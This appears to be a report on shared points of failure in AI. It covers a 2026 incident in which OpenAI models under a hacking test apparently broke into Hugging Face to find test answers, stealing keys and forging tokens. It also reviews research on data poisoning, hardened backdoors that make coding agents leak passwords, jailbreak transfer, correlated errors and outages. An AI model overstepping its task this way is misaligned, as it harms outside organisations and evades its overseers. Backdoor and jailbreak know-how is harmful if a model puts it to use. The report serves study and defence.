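Over a weekend in July 2026, a set of OpenAI models took control of some of the machines that run Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability, and they were apparently searching for the answers to the test. This is the closest any known incident has come to testing the hub as a single point of failure. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered a public model, which is fairly good evidence that users' models stayed intact. It is only weak evidence that the hub would have stopped an intruder who wanted to change them.

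### What the intruder reached

Hugging Face automatically processes the datasets that people upload, for example to show visitors the first few rows. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), a malicious dataset made one of the servers that do this processing run an intruder's commands. The intruder then collected credentials (passwords, keys and tokens that people and programs use to identify themselves) and moved into several internal clusters, groups of machines that run the company's services.

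On 27 July, Hugging Face published a much fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The company counts about 17,600 recovered actions by the intruder in its summary, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI published its own technical report in August. The table combines these accounts with details from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* and Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). Spaces are small applications that users host on the hub.

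| Part of the hub | What the intruder did or held | Limits, as far as the companies found |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and clusters | Ran commands on 41 dataset-processing workers and gained administrator rights in at least one cluster | It ran destructive cloud commands only as simulations |
| Credentials | Read one stored object with 136 keys, and took credentials for the private network, cloud accounts and staff messaging | Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations on its credential and key stores |
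| Source code | Downloaded four private repositories and gained permission to change code | No unauthorised change reached a release |
| Internal database | Read some of it | No writing and no bulk copying |
| Customers' content | Read five datasets that seemed to relate to the test, and some records of searches | No access to other customers' content |
| Public models, datasets and Spaces | Held 14 users' credentials that allowed changes | No tampering |

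The table omits the most worrying item, the theft of the key that Hugging Face uses to sign identity tokens. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian technology firm noze, describes the theft, which let the intruder make its own valid tokens instead of stealing them. OpenAI reports that the intruder used one forged token to download a private 731 MB file from a user's account, so it could impersonate someone else at least to read files.

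The intruder also used public repositories on the hub to store its tools and pass on what it had stolen, so anyone who noticed the repositories in time could have retrieved their contents. According to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, the security company HiddenLayer found two of them and retrieved 510 of the 544 objects inside, including stolen files with most of their contents intact.

### How Hugging Face looked for tampering

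In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. It made a stronger claim about its published packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software), which it described as "verified clean".

The difference makes sense, because software is much easier to check than models. Hugging Face makes its own packages and knows what fingerprint each should have, so it could check the published files against those fingerprints, and noze reports that they matched. The hub's 3 million models belong to other people, who change them all the time for good reasons, so a new fingerprint on a model is not a sign of an intruder.

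By 27 July the company said more definitely that the intrusion had affected no customer-facing models or packages. It had reconstructed the intruder's actions from its own records and from logs it recovered from an outside machine the intruder had used as a base. This was difficult because the intruder had encrypted much of its traffic. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the investigators eventually recovered. They may also have missed actions that left no trace.

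When the timeline came out, noze pointed out that no outside investigator had confirmed it. HiddenLayer and OpenAI now provide some support for it. HiddenLayer's collection is independent, but it covers less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. OpenAI worked from its own records, and the security company CrowdStrike validated its key findings. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the intruder's files, including two that Hugging Face had already replaced during its own response. OpenAI has a reputation to protect, but it would gain little by hiding tampering that Hugging Face might later discover.

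According to noze, Hugging Face's review of the source code found no unauthorised commits or branches. OpenAI, however, reports that the intruder modified a private repository, proposed the change in a draft pull request, and triggered the automated tests that run on proposed code. The pull request was never merged, and the branch no longer exists. The accounts seem to disagree, but they are consistent if Hugging Face meant only that no unauthorised change had shipped, which is how Dubach reads the finding.

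### Whether tampering was possible

The draft pull request is the best evidence that the intruder could do more than read. The intruder had write access to at least some of the company's code and used it. A malicious change to the download library or the hub's own software could have affected users of every model, though it would first have had to pass whatever review the company requires before a release.

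Changing some users' models would have been even easier. The 14 user credentials with write access came from a public dataset, where somebody had presumably left them by accident. Anyone who found them could have changed whatever their owners could change, without breaking into the hub. It is less clear whether the forged tokens or stolen cloud keys would have let the intruder overwrite a popular model's files, because being able to read private files doesn't prove permission to replace public ones.

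The intruder's aims also limited the damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Forlini that the intruder made every destructive cloud request in a mode that simulates the action without performing it. Replacing a popular model wouldn't have helped the intruder find the answers to a test, so the hub's defences against deliberate tampering remain largely untested. A criminal group or a hostile government with the same access might well have tried to replace one.

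### Detection and repair

The intruder had access to Hugging Face's production systems for about two and a half days, from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. The company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort through security alerts, eventually connected the signs. According to noze, several tools had detected the attack as it happened, but the alerts never got the priority they needed. The weekend probably slowed Hugging Face's response, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

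By 16 July, three days after cutting off the intruder, Hugging Face had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials it knew were stolen and begun replacing others as a precaution. Hosted models had refused to process the attack code, so it analysed the logs with an open-weight model on its own machines. It reports that the analysis took hours instead of days. It still didn't know whose models were responsible for the intrusion. OpenAI linked its own models to the intrusion on 20 July and announced this the next day, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported.

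The company may take longer than two and a half days to detect a quieter intruder. This one was very noisy, performing 7,677 of its recovered actions on the Saturday alone. Quieter activity went unnoticed for much longer. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, Reuters reports that OpenAI's models had taken over two user accounts by 13 May and sent oddly formatted files to the hub's servers. An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, worked this out in September, though OpenAI had already disclosed part of it. There is no evidence that the probing led to a break-in, but an intruder who made one careful change to one model would look more like the activity in May than the July intrusion.

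### Earlier incidents

Hugging Face had dealt with stolen credentials before. In 2024 it found that someone had accessed some of the secrets that users store in Spaces, such as the keys an application needs to reach other services. Techzine reports that the company revoked some of the affected tokens. According to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*, it also abolished the tokens that whole organisations shared, which made it easier to trace who had done what, and improved its detection of leaked tokens. The intruder found 14 working credentials two years later, which suggests that leaked tokens are hard to eliminate, partly because users themselves leak them.

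The same year, HiddenLayer found a weakness in the service that converts pickle models to Safetensors. The service had to load each pickle file to convert it, so a malicious file could run code on the service and take over the official account that offers converted copies to publishers. An attacker could then have used that trusted account to propose altered weights for almost any model on the hub, though the model's publisher would still have had to accept them.

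### If an intruder had replaced a popular model

The embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 topped Friedman's ranking with 255.4 million downloads in 30 days, about 9% of the total. If the July intruder had replaced its weights, the hub would have received about 21 million requests for the model during the two and a half days of the intrusion. This estimate assumes that the intruder replaced the file on entering, that Hugging Face restored the original when it cut the intruder off, and that requests continued at their usual rate.

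An ordinary malicious upload reaches far fewer people. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that a researcher checked 3.27 million public repositories in November 2026 and found five malicious ones. They had 2,428 downloads in total, which equals the number of requests the embedding model gets in 25 seconds.

Most of those 21 million requests would come from machines that had already requested the model, so the number of users is much smaller. Longpre and colleagues count about 35 million downloads a month across the hub, on average, after removing repeat requests made on the same day. Friedman's raw monthly count, for only 3,000 models, is 80 times as high. If the same ratio holds for this embedding model, its 8.5 million daily requests come from about 106,000 users. The total over two and a half days would then be between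 106,000 users, if the same ones returned each day, and 265,000, if they were all different.

This estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. The hub has grown since Longpre and colleagues collected their data, so the ratio of 80 is probably too high for the hub as a whole, and the true number of users is probably higher. Automated systems probably check this model more often than most, which would make the number lower. A "user" might be anything from a large company to a student.

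How many of these users would receive the altered file depends on how the intruder replaced it. With a stolen or forged token, it could upload the file as a new version, just as the publisher would. With access to the hub's storage, it might be able to swap the stored file and leave the version history as it was. Caches and pinning protect against different attacks:

| User's situation | Altered file uploaded as a new version | Stored file swapped, history unchanged |
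|---|---|---|
| Model already in memory | Safe until the next restart | Safe |
| Cached copy, default settings | Gets the altered file at the next restart | Keeps the good copy |
| Empty cache, default settings | Gets the altered file | Gets the altered file |
| Empty cache, pinned to a full commit hash | Gets the original | Gets the altered file, unless the software checks its fingerprint |
| Private copy made earlier and not refreshed since, including Microsoft's in Foundry | Safe | Safe |

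With the default settings, a cache protects only against an attacker who swaps a file without publishing a new version, because the software then finds nothing new to download. Pinning keeps out new versions, but a new server still has to download the pinned version, and the file that the hub sends may no longer match its record. The user can detect this by computing the file's fingerprint and comparing it with a value saved before the attack.

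Organisations that constantly start new servers would download the altered file almost immediately. The hub would get about 350,000 requests for the model in the first hour, many of them from such systems. Marlpit, with one rented machine, might avoid the file. If it restarts the machine once a month, at random, and hasn't pinned its embedding model, it has about a one in twelve chance of downloading the altered file during the two and a half days.

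An intruder could also keep the change very brief to avoid notice. Mascellino reports that Zafran, the company that found the flaws in Diffusers, similarly suggested that an attacker could briefly change a popular repository and then change it back. About 5,900 requests for this embedding model would arrive in one minute.

The altered file's possible effects depend on its format. A pickle file might run code on some machines, but a Safetensors file could only change the model's weights. Large changes would be fairly easy to notice in an embedding model. Marlpit processed its clients' documents with the original weights, so if it processed questions with very different ones, the search would return nonsense. A small change might go unnoticed, as might almost any change to a chatbot that still answered fluently.

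An intruder who controlled the hub could alter models from several publishers, whereas an attacker with a stolen publisher's account could change only that publisher's models. Altering several popular models would reach more users but would also give more publishers a chance to notice.

Restoring the original file at the hub wouldn't repair every machine that had downloaded the altered one. If the intruder had uploaded a new version, the good file would become the latest version again, and most machines would fetch it at their next restart. If the intruder had swapped the stored file, the bad copy would be in machines' caches under the correct fingerprint, so their software wouldn't replace it. Somebody would have to clear the cache or check the files by hand. Private copies and derivatives made during those days would stay bad in either case. Hugging Face would also struggle to warn the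 people affected, because most public models can be downloaded without an account.

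## What a shared base model passes on to the systems built from it

An intruder like the one in July 2026 would have to alter a model's files unnoticed, but a flaw already in a base model when its developer releases it passes to other models through ordinary copying and further training. Pinning, fingerprints and safe file formats don't stop it, because it is in the publisher's own weights. With so many new derivatives coming from the Qwen family, one flaw could reach many models. How much of it would remain in them depends on the kind of flaw.

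### Poisoned training data

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. Anyone who controls a model's training can put one in. An outsider may also be able to, by publishing documents that teach the behaviour and waiting for a developer to collect them from the web for training. Researchers call this data poisoning.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, so poisoning a larger model, which trains on more data, would take far more documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed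 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work and 100 were not. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, yet 250 documents still worked, although they made up only 0.00016% of the training data. If the attack had required the same percentage of poisoned data at every size, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents for the largest model.

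The team found the same pattern in smaller experiments with other behaviours. In one, they fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights to obey harmful requests when they included a trigger. How well the attack worked depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

Few attackers would want a backdoor that only produces gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it without any further training, and they leave open whether a behaviour more useful to attackers, such as stealing data in particular circumstances, would take more documents. Their largest model is also small by current standards. Most importantly, they did not test whether backdoors from pre-training survive the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In one of their tests, more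 training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The study is good evidence that a small number of documents can put a backdoor into a base model, but it doesn't show whether the backdoor would still work in a finished product.

### Why a backdoor can survive further training

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to improve its answers to the developer's examples. If none of the examples contains the trigger, the training never directly penalises the hidden behaviour, which fades only as a side effect of other changes.

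Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, describe this side effect mathematically. Let L be the backdoor's loss, a number that is low when the model reliably does what the attacker wants. After one small step of clean training, to a first approximation:

L(after) ≈ L(before) − η (g_b · g_c)

Here η is the size of the step, and the gradients g_b and g_c are the directions of weight change that most quickly raise the backdoor's loss and the loss on the clean examples. Training moves the weights against g_c. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their product is negative, so the backdoor's loss rises and the backdoor weakens. If they are at right angles, the step does not affect the backdoor, and if they point the same way, clean training strengthens it. A backdoor should therefore last longer if it starts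 out strong and its gradient conflicts little with the gradient of clean training.

The team tested this on coding agents, which are language models that read, edit and run software with little supervision. A short comment in a piece of code triggered the hidden behaviour, which was to send a file of passwords to the attacker's server. The researchers put the backdoor into three Qwen models, then acted as a developer who did not know about it. They fine-tuned each model on clean examples and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. They also made a hardened version of each model by training the backdoor further before release, so that it would be stronger and more compatible with clean training. The attacker knew what kind of task the developer intended the model for but did not have the developer's data.

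| Model size (weights) | Ordinary backdoor, before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Hardened backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Each percentage is the share of 100 triggered tests in which the model sent the passwords, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful. Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning did not remove the rest. Even an 8% rate could be useful to an attacker who can put the trigger in many public code repositories.

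The experiment is weaker evidence that a developer would miss the backdoor. None of the models sent the passwords in 100 tests without the trigger, and the two 7-billion-weight versions ended up solving the same 9% of a set of standard programming tasks. But the 30-billion-weight model solved 33.7% of those tasks before the researchers inserted the backdoor and only 6.7% afterwards. A developer who compared the lower score with the model's published score would suspect a problem.

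*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by the length of the input rather than a particular word. The researchers trained a model to reveal its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), then fine-tuned it to sort news articles by topic. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The fine-tuned model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one built from a clean base model, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

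Many derivatives get no further training. Marlpit's everyday chatbot, for example, is a compressed copy, so it has had no further training that might weaken a backdoor. Compression changes the weights slightly and could damage a delicate backdoor, but a strong one would probably survive.

### Attacks that carry over to derivatives

An adversarial input is designed to make a model misbehave, for example by answering a request it would normally refuse. The attacker doesn't have to tamper with the model. If the base model is open-weight, the attacker can study it privately for as long as necessary to develop adversarial inputs, then try them on products built from it. This often works because fine-tuning tends to preserve much of a model's internal representation, the patterns of numbers it converts its input into. An input that exploits those patterns in the base model can therefore exploit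 them in the fine-tuned model too.

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, measured how often adversarial inputs that make a base model comply with harmful requests also work on models fine-tuned from it. They fine-tuned each of eight open-weight chat models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion weights, separately on five common datasets, producing 40 derivatives. The derivatives refused nearly all of the harmful test requests when asked plainly. Adversarial inputs made on the base model with a standard method worked on its derivatives in 9% to 40% of cases, depending on the base. Inputs made with a method the team developed to exploit the shared ancestry worked in 63% to 89% of cases.

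A further comparison suggests that an attack is more likely to carry over between models that share a base. Inputs made on a Llama 2 model and one of its derivatives worked in 40% of attempts against other derivatives of that model, but in 1% to 22% against derivatives of the other seven base models. A different base doesn't rule out transfer, since the team's stronger method often worked across unrelated families as well.

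The stronger attack worked about as often on compressed copies as on full-precision ones, which is a concern for Marlpit. However, the derivatives were all lightly fine-tuned, with a single pass through the training data. The team also tested Llama models with 70 billion weights, but only with adapters, which leave the original weights unchanged.

Heavier retraining seems to make a large difference. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SRAF*, used adversarial inputs for a benign purpose, as fingerprints that let a developer recognise unauthorised copies of its model. The inputs make the original model give a prearranged answer, and a copy that gives the same answer has probably come from it. The simplest version of the method, made on a Llama 2 model, had these success rates:

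| Model tested | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The original Llama 2 model | 78% |
| Three variants trained on human or similar preferences | 34–84% |
| Eight merges with a mathematics model | 18–58% |
| Six fine-tunes | 0–30% |

Among the fine-tunes, the rate was 0% for a programming model and 2% each for a finance model and a mathematics model. Better-designed fingerprints raised the highest rate among the fine-tunes to 60%, but the mathematics model still responded to only 4% of them. Each fingerprint had to produce one exact answer, which is a stricter test than getting a model to misbehave in any way, so the rates probably understate how often a cruder attack would carry over.

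Weaknesses can also spread without shared weights. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 20 open-weight models from three families by how similarly each pair represented harmless prompts. Jailbreaks carried over well between all the most similar pairs, and also carried over between some dissimilar ones. Training one model to imitate another's harmless answers made the two more alike and helped jailbreaks carry over. A model distilled from another may therefore share its weaknesses.

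Image models have this problem too. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports about 20,000 comparisons between a target model and a stand-in that the attacker had built. It found that having the weights of the target's pre-trained base helped the attacker as much as having all the other information about how the developer had made the target.

### The same wrong answers

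Models can also make the same mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the wrong answers, they would have matched 33% of the time. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

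Two models can share more wrong answers than random choice would predict simply because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, asking every question five times. To account for tempting answers, they compared each pair's shared errors with the wrong answers that the other 36 models tended to pick. On average, pairs still shared more wrong answers than this baseline predicted.

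The two researchers also looked for a way to predict which models would fail together. They collected ordinary written answers from each model and measured how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' answers together, which it does better when the texts have similar patterns. The pairs that differed most by this measure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs that differed least (0.086 against 0.167, where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum), but they still agreed more than chance would predict.

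Among some of the strongest recent models, the overlap is considerable. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better, and calculated the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means that one model's errors give no clue to another's, and 1 means that they always err on the same items. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different developers, each judged 91% to 93% of 400 pairs correctly, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

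n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. By this measure, three votes carry little more information than one. The exact figure deserves some caution, because each model made only about 30 errors. If the answer key itself had a dozen mistakes, accurate models would all seem to be wrong on those items, and the correlation would rise.

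A majority vote of several models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Different models also tend to make similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The comparison is loose because the human range comes from earlier work. Surprising events also raise the correlation, since they make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

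*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between the deviations of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, while those of a group of other frontier models averaged 0.90. In the forecasting study, Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74. The two studies may have used different versions of the models, but two developers' models can evidently be nearly independent on some tasks and strongly correlated on others.

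*From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined four models' translations of texts in Pali, an ancient Indian language. It found errors in 258 passages, and in 195 of them only one model had made an error. However, the researchers judged only translations that an automatic measure had flagged as unusual, so they could have missed errors that several models shared.

### How far a common developer or base model explains it

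Kim and colleagues estimated how much several factors add to two models' agreement on wrong answers. In their estimates, "more accurate" means one standard deviation above the average accuracy.

| What the two models have in common | 349 open-weight models | 71 models, many of them proprietary |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | Not measured |
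| Both more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

Common origins matter more on the open-weight leaderboard, while on the other, accuracy matters far more than coming from the same company. Together, the measured factors explain only 34% of the variation between pairs on the open-weight leaderboard and 61% on the other.

Hossain and colleagues' results for the frontier models agree. Errors correlated at an average of 0.42 between models from different developers and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models, so sharing a developer made no visible difference. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07.

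The same researchers tested the effect of a shared base more directly by training two judges from one Qwen model in exactly the same way, except for the random numbers used in training. The two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Sharing a base and training therefore increased the correlation by half or more, but the two judges were still far from identical.

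Customers can't always tell what two models have in common. On the 71-model leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them. The agreement could come from an undisclosed link or from a fault in the leaderboard's data.

For these reasons, a firm can diversify its suppliers more easily than its errors. Adding a second leading model protects the firm if one vendor withdraws its service, but may protect it much less against mistakes. A weaker model's errors are more independent, but it makes more of them. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, a vote among six frontier and five open-weight models was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok reached 93.3% by themselves.

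### Algorithmic monoculture

Economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) sets out the best-known theory of its harm. Each firm can gain by adopting a shared algorithm that is more accurate than its own judgement, but the firms together can end up worse off than if none had adopted it.

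An invented example shows how this can happen. Two firms each want to hire one of the same three candidates. One candidate is strong and the other two are equally weak. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own panel of interviewers or with an algorithm that both can buy. A panel ranks the strong candidate first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%, and the two panels err independently. The algorithm is more accurate, ranking the strong candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

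If both firms use panels, the one that chooses first hires the strong candidate 50% of the time. If it doesn't, the other firm chooses between her and one weak candidate, and its panel prefers her 65% of the time (50% plus half of 30%). Her chance of getting a job is therefore 50% + 50% × 65% = 82.5%, and each firm's chance of hiring her is half that, 41.25%.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two candidates. The strong candidate gets a job unless the algorithm ranks her last, so the probability is 80%, or 40% for each firm. The same method gives the results when only one firm uses the algorithm:

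| A firm's chance of hiring the strong candidate | The other firm uses a panel | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| The firm uses its own panel | 41.25% | 38% |
| The firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. So both buy it, and both end up with 40% instead of the 41.25% they started with, because the second firm can no longer correct the first one's mistake. Their combined result is highest (85.5%) when exactly one of them uses the algorithm, but the other then has a reason to switch.

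The loss in this example is small, and it disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. If the ranking put the strong candidate last only 15% of the time, both firms would gain by sharing it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on how much total welfare a hiring market can lose when firms follow advice in their own interest, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to total welfare in such markets. The paper leaves other models of algorithmic monoculture to future work.

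A limit on the total loss also does not determine who bears it. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) asks whether shared algorithms lead to the same people being rejected everywhere. Suppose 1,000 people apply to 20 firms, and each firm interviews a quarter of them. If the firms choose independently, about 3 people get no interview (1,000 × 0.75²⁰). If all 20 firms use the same ranking, 750 people get none and the other 250 get 20 each. The total is 5,000 interviews in both cases.

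Kim and colleagues simulated this market with real CVs and a real job description. When each of the 20 firms used a language model picked at random from their set, about 20% of applicants got no interview, equivalent to 200 of the 1,000. That is far fewer than with one shared ranking, but many more than with independent choices. Some of the 20% presumably didn't suit the job, and careful human recruiters would have rejected them everywhere too, so the figure doesn't measure unfairness. For the rest, though, applying to more firms would help less than it seems.

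Peng and Garg, two members of Kim's team, argued in earlier work that monoculture may also help applicants on average, because about as many people get jobs as without it and those with several offers can choose the one they prefer.

### Whether downstream changes make systems differ

Few developers sell a base model unchanged. They fine-tune it, write instructions for it and add filters, and if these changes make their products different enough, one flaw in the base model will not affect them all. The evidence that such changes prevent shared flaws is strongest for backdoors and heavy retraining, and weak for prompts and filters.

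In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, ordinary fine-tuning cut the unhardened backdoor's success by 80% to 93%, and deliberate cleaning can remove more. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) hid backdoors in a Qwen model with 8 billion weights, then acted as a defender who didn't know the triggers. They taught the model a second backdoor with a trigger they chose, then trained it to ignore that trigger.

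The first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors in 115 trials. In the others, the old trigger set off the new behaviour, or the old backdoor survived in whole or in part. After the second step, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. This is encouraging because a defender could use this treatment on any downloaded model without knowing whether it had a backdoor. But the researchers did not test it on a backdoor designed to survive further training, and they found traces of the original trigger inside a cleaned model.

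Adversarial inputs are harder to deal with. Tan and colleagues tested existing defences against their stronger attack on the derivatives of four base models, where it had worked 67% to 89% of the time. A filter that blocks unnatural-looking text made no difference. Extra safety instructions reduced the success rate by at most 5 percentage points, and the better of two ways of teaching refusals during fine-tuning still left it at 47% to 72%. The team's own defence worked best, reducing the rate to 18% to 31%. In this defence, the developer secretly rearranges the base model's weights before fine-tuning, which changes its internal representation but not its answers, so the attacker no longer has an exact copy to practise on.

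Fine-tuning can also create weaknesses. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) found that models fine-tuned on some specialised material, including legal and cybersecurity texts, became easier to attack than the original. Two systems built from the same base model may therefore differ because fine-tuning made one of them more vulnerable.

Changing the prompts or training the models further did little to make their mistakes less correlated. Hossain and colleagues used two styles of prompt with five open-weight models acting as judges, and the judges' errors were no less correlated when their prompt styles differed than when they matched. Training three models further as judges lowered their average error correlation only from 0.174 to 0.153. But these judges were all doing the same job. Two products might well differ more in their mistakes if they give a model different documents to work from,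 as Marlpit's search tool does for each law firm.

### Whether flaws in popular models come to light sooner

A model with millions of users has many people looking for its flaws, so concentration might help people find them sooner. This is plausible for mistakes and for weaknesses to adversarial inputs, which researchers can find by testing. It is hard to check, because nobody knows how many flaws remain undiscovered in obscure models, and no experiment appears to have measured the effect. Attackers have the same reason as researchers to study the most popular models, and they don't publish what they find.

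The argument is much weaker for backdoors. Ordinary use reveals a backdoor only if somebody includes the trigger, and an attacker can choose a trigger that nobody would type by accident, so a million more users might add almost nothing to the chance of finding it. Popularity could still help indirectly, because a large company would have good reason to inspect or clean a base model that thousands of others rely on.

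When a flaw is found, the developer can release a corrected base model, but existing derivatives keep the old weights until their publishers remake them. In a chain of four models, the median length in Stalnaker and colleagues' data, three publishers might have to remake their models one after another. For Marlpit's everyday chatbot, the repair would depend on a volunteer who may have lost interest years ago.

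## Outages, withdrawn access and changes of owner

A model can become unavailable without an attack or a flaw in its weights. The machines that run it may fail, its developer may retire it or drop a customer, or a new owner may change the terms. A company that holds the weights can usually keep using the model through all of these except a failure of its own machines. A customer of a hosted model depends on the provider for every request, and needs a working substitute if the provider stops serving it. Models that are obvious substitutes for each other can fail together, as three did on one morning in September 2026.

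### The failure of Amazon's Virginia region

The largest region of Amazon's cloud, us-east-1 in Northern Virginia, had an outage of about 14.5 hours in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* dates it from 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October to 2:20 pm the next day. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* reports that thousands of sites and apps crashed or slowed down, including Signal and Snapchat. Converge Digest counts over 75 affected Amazon services, including SageMaker, which companies use to train and run models.

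The fault began in the address records for DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services rely on. One program regularly drew up a new list of the machines that should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three identical programs put the lists into effect, working independently so that the others could continue if one failed. That night one of the three fell behind. While it was working through an old list, another finished applying a newer one and started deleting outdated lists. The slow program then overwrote the new list with its old one, because it had checked the list's age only at the start. The clean-up deleted that old list too, which left DynamoDB with no addresses, and the automation couldn't repair the record. This accident could not have happened with only one program applying lists, so the backup arrangement helped to cause the outage.

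Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 am, but the knock-on failures lasted another twelve hours. EC2, the service that rents out machines, must check each physical server every few minutes to be able to start new machines on it, and those checks needed DynamoDB. When DynamoDB came back, so many servers were waiting that their checks timed out before the system could finish them, and AWS had no established procedure for this. Once the engineers had cleared that queue, new machines started without working connections because of a backlog of network settings. The load balancers, which share out traffic, then wrongly marked healthy machines as faulty and removed them.

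Machines that were already running stayed up. If Marlpit had been renting one in Virginia, its downloaded models would have kept working, as long as the rest of the product used none of the failed services. Restarting that machine, or starting a second one for the Monday morning rush, could have failed. An outage at Hugging Face has much the same effect.

Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could switch to those, although the copies had stopped receiving the latest changes from Virginia. For about an hour and a half, some customers of Amazon's data warehouse, Redshift, couldn't run queries anywhere in the world, because the software looked up one type of login in Virginia. Customers also couldn't open a support case until 2:40 am, because an account-checking system locked out legitimate users after the support centre had moved to another region as planned.

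The calculation for the bank and the insurer that share a Dublin region was based on the region being down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. The Virginia failure alone lasted longer than that, though not every service was down the whole time.

### Three chatbots down on one morning

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had trouble within about an hour and a half of one another. The times below come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) and two Pulsetic monitoring records, *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) and *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Other accounts differ by some minutes.

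| Service | Trouble began (Pacific time) | Trouble ended | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:26 am | 9:16 am | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 am | About 10:00 am | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 am | 9:55 am | A routing error, fixed at about 8:17, and then a second period of errors |

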